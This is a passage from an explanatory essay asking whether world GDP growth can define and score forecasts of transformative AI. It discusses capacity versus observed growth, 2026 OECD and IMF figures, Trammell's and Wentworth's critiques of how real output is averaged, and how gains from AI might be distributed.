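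She had good reason to include the condition. Suppose she predicts transformative AI by 2040 and a company builds it in 2038, but its government takes over the system for military use and world growth stays at 3%. Without the condition, her forecast would count as wrong even though the AI existed and could do everything she expected, and a funder worried about the dangers of such a system would draw the wrong lesson.

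Regulation could have a similar effect without the secrecy of Kokotajlo's imagined cold war. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes people who expect governments to stop AI from bringing innovations to fields such as housing and medicine. If they are right, powerful AI might exist for years without making everyone richer. For the same reason, Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects grow. If governments gradually lifted their restrictions over several decades, a sudden improvement in ability could change the economy only slowly.

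The word "profitable" is ambiguous, however. If the law requires a human architect to design every house, a firm can't profit from an AI that designs them at a tenth of the cost. Read literally, the condition then excludes housing, and a government could stop an AI from counting as transformative by passing enough laws. Cotra seems to have meant something broader, since she told the Future of Life Institute that she imagined developers "just selling them in a free market". That means ignoring a ban on AI architects, but it leaves open whether to ignore safety tests for new drugs or planning rules for factories as well, and the imagined growth gets faster with each rule ignored.

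Davidson's report defines more exactly what AI can do in practice. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the AI and the surrounding work would be profitable, and if organisations could do so within a year by making it a priority. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. A firm could test whether AI can readily perform a single task by trying it.

Estimating growth from the tasks AI can do is harder. In Davidson's model, even unlimited mental work would raise output only about fourfold if the world's machines and technology stayed as they were. Increasing the number of human-level AI systems from 100 billion to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. How much an AI can raise growth therefore depends on the factories and equipment around it as well as its own abilities.

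### Growth that nobody can observe

Statistical agencies can't measure the growth an AI would have caused if people had used it differently, so economists can only estimate it with a model. Korinek and colleagues start from assumed paths for AI's abilities and calculate paths for output, wages and unemployment. Sytsma's study for RAND assumes that AI is deployed safely and successfully, which Sytsma describes as unproven.

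Two economists could agree completely about what an AI can do and still disagree about how much it could raise economic growth. In the weak-link formula, the gain from automating all cognitive work ranged from 14% to about 240%, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Growth figures from an economy where people barely use the AI would not show which estimate was right.

People can check some steps in a forecast of capacity. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's assumptions with data since 2020. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for software improvements. This tests their forecasts of when developers could afford to train a very large model, but not whether such a model would raise growth tenfold.

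The table shows the four possible combinations of capacity and observed growth, with 30% standing for fast growth and 3% for ordinary growth.

| Capacity for tenfold growth | Observed growth | Example | Verdict by capacity | Verdict by observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 30% | Firms everywhere use the AI, and output booms | Transformative | Transformative |
| Present | 3% | A government keeps the AI for its armed forces | Transformative | Not transformative |
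| Absent | 30% | The world rebuilds after a disaster | Not transformative | Transformative, unless the rule excludes recoveries |
| Absent | 3% | AI helps with office work but changes little else | Not transformative | Not transformative |

The two readings agree when capacity and observed growth are both high or both low, although when both are high, someone still has to show that AI caused the boom. A rebuilding boom is fairly easy to correct for, because a rule based on the previous peak excludes it. In the smaller American booms of 2004 and 2021, growth rose for reasons unrelated to a new kind of economy.

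The military example is much harder to deal with. If growth is only 3%, an observer can't tell whether transformative AI doesn't exist or exists but nobody is using it in the economy. So anyone who forecasts capacity can always explain away low growth by saying that people aren't using the AI everywhere it would be profitable.

Low growth can still be evidence against capacity, and how strong it is depends on what one expects people to do with the AI. Suppose someone starts out thinking that transformative AI is equally likely to exist or not. They are sure that growth will be ordinary without it. With it, they see a 90% chance of ordinary growth in the first year, because firms need time to put it to use. After a year of ordinary growth, the probability that the AI exists is

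0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

That is hardly any change. If they expect only a 20% chance that growth would stay ordinary for ten years, ten such years lower the probability to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. But someone who expects governments to lock the AI away might put the chance of ordinary growth at 90% even over ten years, and the same published figures would leave them at 47%.

### Karnofsky and the superforecasters

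Karnofsky faced the problem of scoring forecasts in 2021, when he published his probabilities for transformative AI. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In these forecasts, he described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

The reader who had suggested that ordinary computing might already qualify objected that such definitions fell far short of what Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters, would require. Tournament organisers have to decide whether each event has happened, so they need questions that leave little room for argument. The reader asked how anyone would measure an impact on "the world's trajectory", a phrase from one version of the definition. Karnofsky conceded that the concept wasn't ready for superforecasters,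 though he thought most people could get a good idea of what it meant. The reader replied that forecasters should state that limitation before attaching a probability to a year.

Tournaments often score a forecast by the square of its error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster might give a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration by some year, and a government might then keep the AI for its armed forces.

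Judged by observed growth: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Judged by capacity: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

The same forecast scores very well or very badly depending only on which reading of the question the judges choose.

Dropping Cotra's condition would solve the scoring problem, but the forecast would then be about observed growth, which also depends on what companies sell, what governments permit and whether there is a war. The forecaster who used the rule of 130% of the previous peak, for example, had estimated when there would be enough computing power to train a very capable AI. A critic pointed out that he still had to estimate the chance that training it would produce the growth in his definition, since the first such system might be expensive and have very uneven abilities.

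Kokotajlo considers the defence that world output is at least concrete and easy to measure, but he would rather have an imprecise definition that captures what he cares about than a precise one that doesn't. That is a reasonable preference for someone deciding what to worry about, though a precise question about something slightly less important may be more useful for finding out whose forecasts to trust.

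### The figures for late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the OECD forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). This is the newest official figure, but it is a forecast because the year isn't over. The table shows how forecasts for 2026 have changed during the year.

| Publisher | Date of forecast | World growth in 2026 |
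|---|---|---|
| IMF | January | 3.3% |
| IMF | April | 3.1% |
| IMF | July | 3.0% |
| OECD | September | 2.9% |
| IMF | October | 3.1% |
| OECD | December | 3.2% |

None of these figures is high by recent standards. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News, and by an average of 3.7% a year in 2000–2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. Judged by observed growth, AI has not transformed the world economy. Growth would have to be more than nine times as high to reach 30%, and about six times as high to reach 20%, so neither different weights nor revisions to the data could change this conclusion.

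AI's recent results in mathematics suggest a very different picture from the growth figures. On the day of the OECD's forecast, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

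Progress in software has been rapid too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel once took people 20 years of combined work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a new benchmark that grades changes to software by whether a project's maintainer would accept them.

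These results don't settle the question of capacity either. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model would have to automate a wide variety of tasks, probably overlapping considerably with what people can do. Proving theorems and writing software are only some of those tasks. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited ability in software alone would raise output by only about 2% in total.

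Growth of 3.2% also doesn't show that today's AI lacks the capacity to transform the economy, because people are far from using it wherever it would be profitable. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day at work, and that most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. Some AI developers also have models that they use only internally, so customers can't buy those models' work.

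The OECD does offer an estimate closer to capacity. It estimates that AI could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Adding 0.6 points to this year's growth would give 3.8%, far short of a tenfold rise. This is some evidence that AI is not yet transformative even on Cotra's reading, but the estimate depends on the OECD's assumptions about adoption and productivity, which someone who expects AI to take over research or most office work would not accept.

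One informal prediction about growth can already be checked. Kokotajlo recalls people telling him that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should also see close to a 50% chance of world growth reaching 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was less than half that. For people who expect AI to speed up the economy gradually, this is evidence against transformative AI by 2032. Kokotajlo thinks powerful AI could arrive before growth rises noticeably, so he rejects the link between the two predictions and has little reason to change his mind because of the 2025 figure.

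AI's effect on growth so far is hard to find in the total. Much of it seems to come from building data centres and making chips, which counts as output whether or not the AI that runs on them is useful. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that the IMF describes AI investment as a boost to demand and says it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. Meanwhile, war in the Middle East has pushed growth down. According to the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in April that growth had been steady at around 3.3% and that the IMF had been about to raise its forecasts when the war began.

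This makes it difficult to score more modest forecasts of AI's effects. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. In 2023, for example, economists at Goldman Sachs predicted an extra 1.5 percentage points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted 2.8. Checking such a forecast requires knowing how fast the economy would have grown without AI, and nobody publishes that figure. A tenfold rise in growth would be obvious whatever the baseline, but an extra half a point could easily go unnoticed. Between September and December, the OECD changed its growth forecast for 2026 by 0.3 points, more than the lower end of the gain it expects from AI.

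## How real output is averaged, and why it can miss a technological leap

A very large advance in technology can fail to show up in the growth figures because of how statisticians combine thousands of goods into one growth rate, no matter how good the data are.

### Growth as a weighted average

Nobody can add a tonne of rice to a haircut. Statisticians therefore work out how fast the quantity of each good is growing and average these rates, giving more weight to the goods that people spend more on. The economist Philip Trammell sets out the formula in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026):

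g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here g is real growth, g₁ is the growth rate of the quantity of good 1, and σ₁ is that good's *spending share*, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. The shares add up to 1. The formula describes consumption, so the examples below assume that people consume everything they produce.

Suppose people spend 5% of their money on computing, which grows by 40% a year, and 95% on everything else, which grows by 2%. Real growth is

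0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

Computers then become so cheap that they take only 1% of spending, although their quantity still grows by 40% a year. Now real growth is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.4%

Computing is improving as fast as before, but it adds 0.4 percentage points to growth instead of 2.

### When the average tracks wellbeing

Weighting by spending makes sense because the average tracks wellbeing exactly if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are *homothetic*, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. Economists can then represent these preferences with a utility function U, a formula that ranks collections of goods by how much people want them, chosen so that doubling every quantity doubles U.

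The proof is short. Shoppers buy each good until one more dollar spent on it would bring them no more satisfaction than a dollar spent on anything else. Relative prices therefore match the goods' *marginal utilities*, the extra utility from one more unit of each. This makes the spending share of good 1

σ₁ = U₁x₁ / U

where x₁ is its quantity and U₁ its marginal utility. Multiplying every good's share by its growth rate and adding the results gives the growth rate of U. More real output then always means more utility. The order in which the goods became plentiful makes no difference, because U depends only on what people have now.

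Neither condition holds in practice. People have different tastes, and Elon Musk, as Trammell points out, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. In an interview with Epoch AI in October 2025, Trammell imagined the people of the Golden Horde, a successor state of the Mongol empire, consuming nothing but horses. Going from five horses to ten doubles their output, so with enough horses their output could reach any level. Yet they might never be as well off as a middle-class American, whose output is finite.

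When the conditions fail, real growth can depend on the order of events. In an invented economy where utility is ln(meals) + concerts, each extra meal is worth less than the last, while every extra concert is worth the same. If *c* is the number of concerts, people spend 1/(1 + c) of their money on meals and c/(1 + c) on concerts. They start with one meal and one concert each, and end with 100 meals and nine concerts.

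- If meals become plentiful first, they have half of all spending throughout their hundredfold rise, which multiplies real output by 100^(1/2), or 10. The rise in concerts then multiplies it by (1 + 9)/(1 + 1), or 5. In total, output grows 50-fold.
- If concerts become plentiful first, output again rises by a factor of 5. But meals now have only a tenth of all spending, so their hundredfold rise multiplies output by 100^(1/10), or about 1.6. In total, output grows about 8-fold.

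Everybody starts and ends with exactly the same things in both cases, but the average growth rate over 60 years would be 6.7% in one and 3.5% in the other.

Trammell told Epoch AI that this is possible for a whole country. He imagined a second United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless preferences are homothetic, unchanging and the same for everyone, any growth figure could be produced by some alternative history like this. He concluded that real output isn't really a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists have quantities like this too, since the work done in moving an object can depend on the route. A measure that depends on the route is awkward for comparing two possible futures, because they may reach similar outcomes by different routes.

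### A new good that slows growth

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell uses the same kind of utility function to show that growth can be slow after machines have taken over all production. The example starts with a single good whose quantity rises by 2% a year, so output also grows by 2%.

In year 0, each person has one unit of the old good, and a technological advance automates all production and makes a new good possible. For the next 14 years, productivity rises by 30% a year for both goods. People value the new good more than additional units of the old one, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good. After 14 years, each person has one unit of the old good and about 66 of the new.

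Productivity in the new good then stops rising, while productivity in the old good starts to grow by 100% a year. Each time the quantity of the old good doubles, its price relative to the new good halves, so its spending share stays at 1/67. Real growth is therefore

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5%

This is lower than the 2% from before the advance, even though output of the old good at least doubles every year.

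Without the new good, growth would have been 30% a year for 14 years and 100% a year from then on. In year 14, people would have had about 67 units of the old good, for a utility of ln 67, or about 4.2. With the new good, their utility is about 66, even though real output has risen 67-fold in both worlds. After that, the old good grows equally fast in both, so the gap in utility never closes, although output grows by 100% a year without the new good and 1.5% a year with it.

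The example only partly undermines growth as a yardstick. Growth rises from 2% to 30% in year 0 and stays there for 14 years, so anyone watching for a tenfold rise would see one. The low growth afterwards isn't misleading about wellbeing, since doubling the old good adds only 0.7 to a utility of more than 66. But it is misleading about technology, because someone who saw only the 1.5% figure wouldn't know that factories were at least doubling their output of the old good every year.

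### Food and string quartets

Trammell's 2026 essay gives an example with no boom. An economy produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. The supply of performances is soon growing by 1% a year, while food continues to grow by 5%. People can get only so much satisfaction from each good, however much of it they have.

As food becomes plentiful, each additional meal is worth less, and people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. When quartets account for half of all spending, real growth is 3%. When they account for 90%, it is 1.4%, and eventually it approaches 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too, but real output is lower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

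Suppose the quartets later disband. Real output falls because the quantity of music shrinks. People now have what they would have had without the invention, a lot of food and nothing else, but their real output is permanently lower.

Trammell and Jones (2026) argue in *When GDP Misleads* that real output can't be defended as a measure of production even if welfare is set aside. In their version, the same workers can either grow food or play music, and the economy without quartets eventually has vastly more measured output but still isn't better.

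Output also leaves out free apps and home cooking, but that is a separate problem. Surveys can in principle correct for free goods by asking people how much money they would accept to go without them, as *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) does for Facebook. Even with perfect surveys, the average would still depend on the path the economy takes.

### Countries, decades and possible futures

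Rich countries are generally better places to live than poor ones, and Trammell accepts that real output is closely correlated with prosperity when we compare countries at one time, nearby years in one country, or distant decades or centuries. But he argues that the correlation is weak across possible technological futures. Given two random futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one in which output had grown more slowly.

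He shows how all of this can be true at once with a long list of possible goods. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent the first *n* goods, long-run growth is 5/n%. Each invention makes people better off but slows growth, so across the possible futures, the more prosperous a future is, the lower its output. But within any one future, countries with higher output have more of every good, output falls when bad harvests make people worse off, and output is higher in later centuries, when people have more goods and more of each.

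Some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old goods, so the list may look selective. Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might still mean slower growth. First, researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, so each one improves more slowly. If a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 5% a year in one good, they might manage only 2.5% in each of two. Second, people get better at making a good by making it, and a new good is expensive at first, so they make little of it and learn slowly.

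AI that invents new goods could have this effect even if people used it as widely as Cotra's definition assumes, because inventing goods is profitable. An AI could therefore do everything its makers hoped and still be unable to produce tenfold growth.

Some shaky evidence suggests that the gap between output and prosperity has mattered in the past. Trammell and Jones use what Americans will give up to reduce their risk of dying to estimate that lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940. The usual calculation from consumption gives roughly a doubling. But their result depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method implies that utility has fallen by more than half.

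### When every good becomes free

GDP growth need not explode even if the production of every good does, though economists often assume it must. *Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP* (Trammell, 2025) describes a counterexample, and Trammell's 2026 essay gives a similar example using books. Anyone can now get unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*. If people read only old stories, the growth rate of everything they read would already have exploded. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

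The model has infinitely many goods, each of which becomes free on a fixed date. Until then, productivity in making the good is 1 divided by the time left, so it rises faster and faster and reaches infinity on that date. Each good gives a person at most one unit of utility, however much of it they consume. People take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their money on the goods that will become free soonest.

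Trammell doesn't specify the unit of time. If it is a century, people buy only goods that will become free within the next hundred years. The table tracks four of these goods. Each good's spending weight is relative to the average good people are buying.

| Years until the good is free | Yearly growth in its quantity | Spending weight | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.5% | 0.38 | 4% |
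| 50 | 2.9% | 1.39 | 4% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.92 | 4% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 0.18 | 4% |

A good with 90 years to go grows quickly because people have only just started buying it, but they spend little on it. A good with one year to go grows even faster, and by then it is so cheap that they spend still less. Growth times weight is the same for every good, so real growth is 4% a year forever. (With a shorter unit of time it would be higher, but still constant.)

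The exact constancy comes from the formulas Trammell chose, but the pattern of spending has some support. Trammell cites the economist James Bessen, who found that the shares of spending on several important types of goods rose as the goods became more abundant, then fell as people approached having enough. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) also explains how a constant number of new goods in each period can produce steady growth without an exponential rise in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

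Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell. Before then, growth mostly meant more people living in much the same way, which in economic terms is more copies of one thing. Since then, it has mostly meant new kinds of goods. If he is right, comparing a future rise in growth with the acceleration before 1900 is risky, because the growth rate then was measuring a different kind of change.

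### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from smooth output curves about whether technology advances smoothly. Some people argue that the effects of AI should arrive smoothly because output has grown smoothly through several technological revolutions, and Wentworth once took this argument seriously.

American real output has risen only about sixfold since 1960. Yet he guesses that an equivalent of his laptop, smartphone or internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. He explains the difference by imagining an economy that produces only apples and brass.

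| | Apples | Brass |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 3 units at $1 | 3 units at $1 |
| Year 1 | 3 units at $1 | 15 units at $0.10 |

At year 0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18, but at year 1 prices the same quantities show a rise of only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Statisticians who use recent prices give little weight to anything that has become very cheap, so Wentworth concludes that real output mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He argues that even after a huge leap in AI, some things, such as paintings by the old masters, would remain as hard to produce as ever and would then have most of the weight.

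Official American figures no longer use the prices of a single year. In 1996 the agency that produces them switched to *chaining*, which compares each period with the one before, using prices from both, and then multiplies the results together. For apples and brass, the American method takes the geometric mean of the two answers, √(3 × 1.36), which is about 2, so the leap in brass would appear as a doubling of output.

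Wentworth thinks his conclusion survives chaining over long periods, but he grants that rapid growth in one industry can raise chained growth for several years, until its prices have fallen far enough to reduce its weight. This matters for forecasts of AI because a leap in an industry that takes a third of spending would be very visible while it was happening, even if people later spent almost nothing on its products. His argument is more convincing about the past, because steady growth of 3% a year is compatible with technology that advanced in jumps, as long as each jump affected goods that had a small share of spending at the time.

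Wentworth believes that output at old prices would better indicate how strange the future will look to people today, just as output at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagrees. In a comment on his 2025 post, he replied that if somebody found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices might grow enormously without the world looking strange. In 2026 he added the example of turning the oceans into orange juice. At old prices, this would be an economic explosion beyond anything in history, but its main effect would be free orange juice for people on the beach.

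Jess Riedel, another commenter on the 2025 post, made the same point with real figures. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes nearly 10^21 of them a year. At 1949 prices, they would be worth about 10^24 dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's annual output today. Choosing a different base year doesn't solve the problem, because old prices give too much weight to goods that have become cheap and new prices give them very little.

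### Riedel's objection

Economists have long known that slow-growing industries can hold back overall growth. William Baumol observed that services such as live music take a rising share of spending because their productivity barely improves while other things get cheaper. Economists call this effect *Baumol's cost disease*, and the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are a related idea. Riedel argued that Trammell's 2025 example is basically Baumol's cost disease and has little to do with either automation or new goods.

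To show this, Riedel rebuilt the example with both goods available from the start. Productivity grows much faster in one than in the other, say 3% a year against 0.2%. People buy only the fast-growing good until they have so much of it that the slow-growing one becomes more attractive. Spending then shifts, and growth falls from 3% towards 0.2%, without anyone inventing or automating anything. If AI made productivity grow ten times as fast in both, growth would fall from 30% towards 2%, but at each stage it would still be ten times as high as it would otherwise have been.

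On this view, growth slows when people's wants reach a turning point, and there is no particular reason to expect AI to arrive at the same time. Riedel concluded that the past remains a reasonable guide. If people's wants are odd in some way, asking what they would do if they were much richer can teach us more about it than guessing which products AI will make possible.

Trammell agreed that the mechanism was basically Baumol's, but he had wanted to show something about it that people usually miss. Weak-link arguments apply while some tasks still need people, but in his example growth is slow even after machines do everything. He disagreed that the timing would be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production would probably also allow people to make things they would not otherwise make, and these might improve at very different rates. The turning point could also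 come late. After 25 years of 30% annual growth, the economy would be about 700 times as large, and what people want could change at any point along the way.

Riedel was not convinced and asked what product would be impossible without full automation, even with unlimited time to develop it. The only example that came to mind was a hand-made painting of a fully automated economy. Trammell responded by adding "new goods" to the title of his post. Riedel accepted the new title but still thought that only extreme assumptions would make the world after full automation behave differently from the world before it.

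Their disagreement depends on whether AI would bring forward the same inventions in the same order or change which goods appear and how fast each one improves. In the first case, Riedel's argument would be strong, because growth would rise along with everything else. Trammell's argument depends on the second case, which seems likely to some extent but could raise or lower growth. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and that they could add to growth if they improved faster than average.

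Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, suggested that the outcome depends on whether the new goods need much human labour. In the past they often did, which helped keep wages up. He expected that if machines could make AI's new goods unaided, productivity in them would not stall. Trammell replied that productivity doesn't have to stall for output to grow at only a steady rate. In his model where every good becomes free, output grows steadily even though the quantity of each good grows faster and faster.

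### Korinek's two islands

In his review of Davidson's report on explosive growth, Korinek first asked "growth in what?" and gave a different reason why output might miss a transformation. Statisticians count final goods, which include the buildings and equipment that firms buy. They don't separately count *intermediate goods*, such as a baker's flour or the electricity and maintenance for an AI system.

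Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil and other simple goods, and their technology hardly improves. The AIs' technology doubles every year, and they sell remarkable services to the humans. But these services are only a small part of what the humans consume, and the AIs' demand for energy raises its price every year. Output on the human island rises modestly, while output on the AI island nearly doubles every year. Korinek thinks this could continue indefinitely.

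The spending-share formula shows how measured growth on the human island could stay low even if the neighboring economy doubled. Suppose AI services make up 2% of what the humans consume and double in a year, which adds 2 percentage points to growth. If energy makes up 5% and rising prices force people to use 20% less of it, growth falls by 1 point. The net addition to measured growth would be 1 percentage point.

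No island like this exists in today's accounts. Humans own the data centres, and statisticians count a new data centre as investment, as Korinek notes for server farms. An AI boom that people paid for would therefore raise output while the data centres were being built. Output would stay low only if the AIs expanded mainly by using things that count as intermediate goods, or if they owned and built things that statisticians left out.

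Unlike Trammell's examples, Korinek's could be bad for people. He writes that human output might even fall if AI made energy and other scarce resources expensive enough. Growth might therefore be slow either in a richer world full of new goods or in a poorer one where machines outbid people for energy, and we could not tell which from the growth figure alone.

### How likely these outcomes are

Korinek described an AI boom with a relatively stagnant human economy as "one of the central scenarios for me personally". Wentworth thinks it pretty likely that AI will leave at least some goods largely unchanged. Neither gives a probability. Riedel expects very advanced AI to bring rapid growth in real output, as long as some people have desires with no obvious limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

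Trammell, who has given the most detailed estimates, thought in February 2025 that sufficiently advanced AI was much more likely than not to eventually push world growth above 10% a year, the fastest rate that a few East Asian economies have sustained for long periods. He did not consider his new-goods argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth. That October he told Epoch AI that growth of ten times today's rate was more likely than not within five decades. He put the odds of still faster growth at about 50%.

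By August 2026 Trammell was slightly less confident of a tenfold rise. He now sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold growth to no more than ten times its present rate. It might be a natural resource, but also unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch. He notes that banning people from renting out beaches would make growth explode again, just as banning string quartets would raise it in his example, and that neither ban would make anyone better off.

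In the other two-thirds of cases, machines can make everything that matters, including more machines. Growth then depends on how fast they can copy themselves and how much of their output goes into new machines. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell thinks machines could probably do far better. His central case is a peak growth rate between one million and ten million times today's. But he is so unsure how to extend growth accounting to such a world that he sees a one-in-four chance that the peak is at most ten times today's rate, and the same chance that it is more than a trillion times today's rate.

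Adding the two ways of staying at or below a tenfold rise gives

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is therefore close to Trammell's median estimate of the highest growth rate the world will ever reach. Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, but he gives only even odds that growth will ever rise more than tenfold.

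## What one total leaves out: power, distribution, safety and direction

Even if statisticians solved every problem of averaging and measured the world's real output perfectly, they would still have a single number, and very different worlds can have the same total. Forecasters can ignore those differences only if output moves with the other things people care about, which is the last of the four premises in the argument for the growth yardstick. The best evidence for that premise comes from the industrial revolution.

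### Six measures that rose together

Open Philanthropy used a chart by Luke Muehlhauser, then its employee, to explain how large a change it meant by "transformative". In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser lists the aspects of well-being that seem most fundamental to him and looks for measures of each that go back to 1000 BCE, settling on six.

| Measure | What it stands for | Figures before 1800 |
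|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years |
| Output per person | Economic well-being | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people not in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | A slowly rising line, since nearly everyone was extremely poor |
| Energy captured per person | Power to get things done | The historian Ian Morris's estimates for the leading regions of East and West |
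| War-making capacity | Technology | Morris's estimates for the same regions |
| Share of people living in democracies | Political freedom | Zero, because the dataset starts in 1800 |

Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity because a society that can send bombs around the world in hours can also send people and goods, and because historians have recorded wars unusually well.

All six lines bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years over the pre-industrial era, then rose by about 36. Output per person had stayed between $90 and $200 since ancient times, but reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser remarks that the measures could easily have risen and fallen independently. Because they rose together, a forecaster who knew only one of them could have guessed the rest.

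The agreement before 1800 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Muehlhauser had to draw three of the six lines himself where he had no yearly figures. The measures most likely to disagree are also missing. He found no long-run data on happiness or on trust and community, and he tried to chart slavery but gave up. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations*, he guesses that slavery did not follow the other measures closely until about 1900. He also suspects that, with complete data, two underlying factors, productivity and political freedom, would explain most of the variation in human well-being. If he is right, output could stand in for productivity but would not reliably track political freedom.

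Over shorter periods, even the available measures did not always improve together. Researchers writing for LSE (2022), the London School of Economics, studied England between 1760 and 1850. They found that working hours and inequality rose until around 1800. Wages then grew quickly, but health stagnated for the first half of the 19th century. Over the whole period, better health added more to welfare than higher material living standards did, so wages alone would understate the improvement.

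Income and human development were similarly mismatched across world regions in the 20th century. *Augmented Human Development* (2021) measures human development by combining income with other measures, including longevity and political and civil liberties. From the late 1920s, the relative gap in human development between the rich OECD countries and the rest of the world shrank, while the relative gap in average income grew.

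Economic output and other measures, such as health, can diverge for 50 years, which is hard to see on a chart covering 3,000. These periods matter for AI because forecasters expect the transition to take decades or less. A faster transition might also shorten them, but half a century of stagnant health compressed into five years could still do a lot of harm.

### Whether they would move together again

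There is reason to expect political freedom and output to diverge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. Governments depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators. They needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated armies to fight, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships needed some popular support.

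AI could remove much of that dependence. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies and uses AI systems for most of its administration has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The economist Jakub Growiec notes that human rights, democracy and the welfare state spread while the demand for skilled labour was rising, and he fears that these trends could easily reverse if machines did all the work.

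The argument is plausible but hard to test, because every past state has relied on human labour. People also have protections that don't depend on their being useful, such as votes and constitutions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can weaken these too, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence law and public opinion.

Income, energy and technology would probably still rise together, because each helps to produce the others. Health might follow if people could afford the new medicine. Political freedom is the least likely to rise with the others, and it matters most to anyone worried about who will control advanced AI.

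### Who receives the gains

Imagine two worlds in which output grows by 30% a year for ten years, from 100 to about 1,379. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, so suppose that workers in both worlds start with 60.

- In the first world, workers keep their 60% share. Their total pay rises to about 827.
- In the second, AI replaces most of them and their share falls to 3%. Their total pay falls to about 41.

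Workers as a group lose from the boom if their share drops below 60/1,379, or about 4.4%. They might still do well in the second world if they owned stock in the AI companies or if governments paid everyone a basic income, but the growth rate wouldn't show whether they did.

The same boom can also add very different amounts to well-being, depending on who receives the extra income. Muehlhauser points out that $500 helps someone living on $2 a day far more than someone living on $50,000 a year. In a simple model of this, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If 100 people with equal incomes share the boom equally, each person's income doubles about 3.8 times. If one of them receives all the extra output, that person's income doubles about 10.3 times and the others' incomes don't change, for an average of about 0.1 doublings per person.

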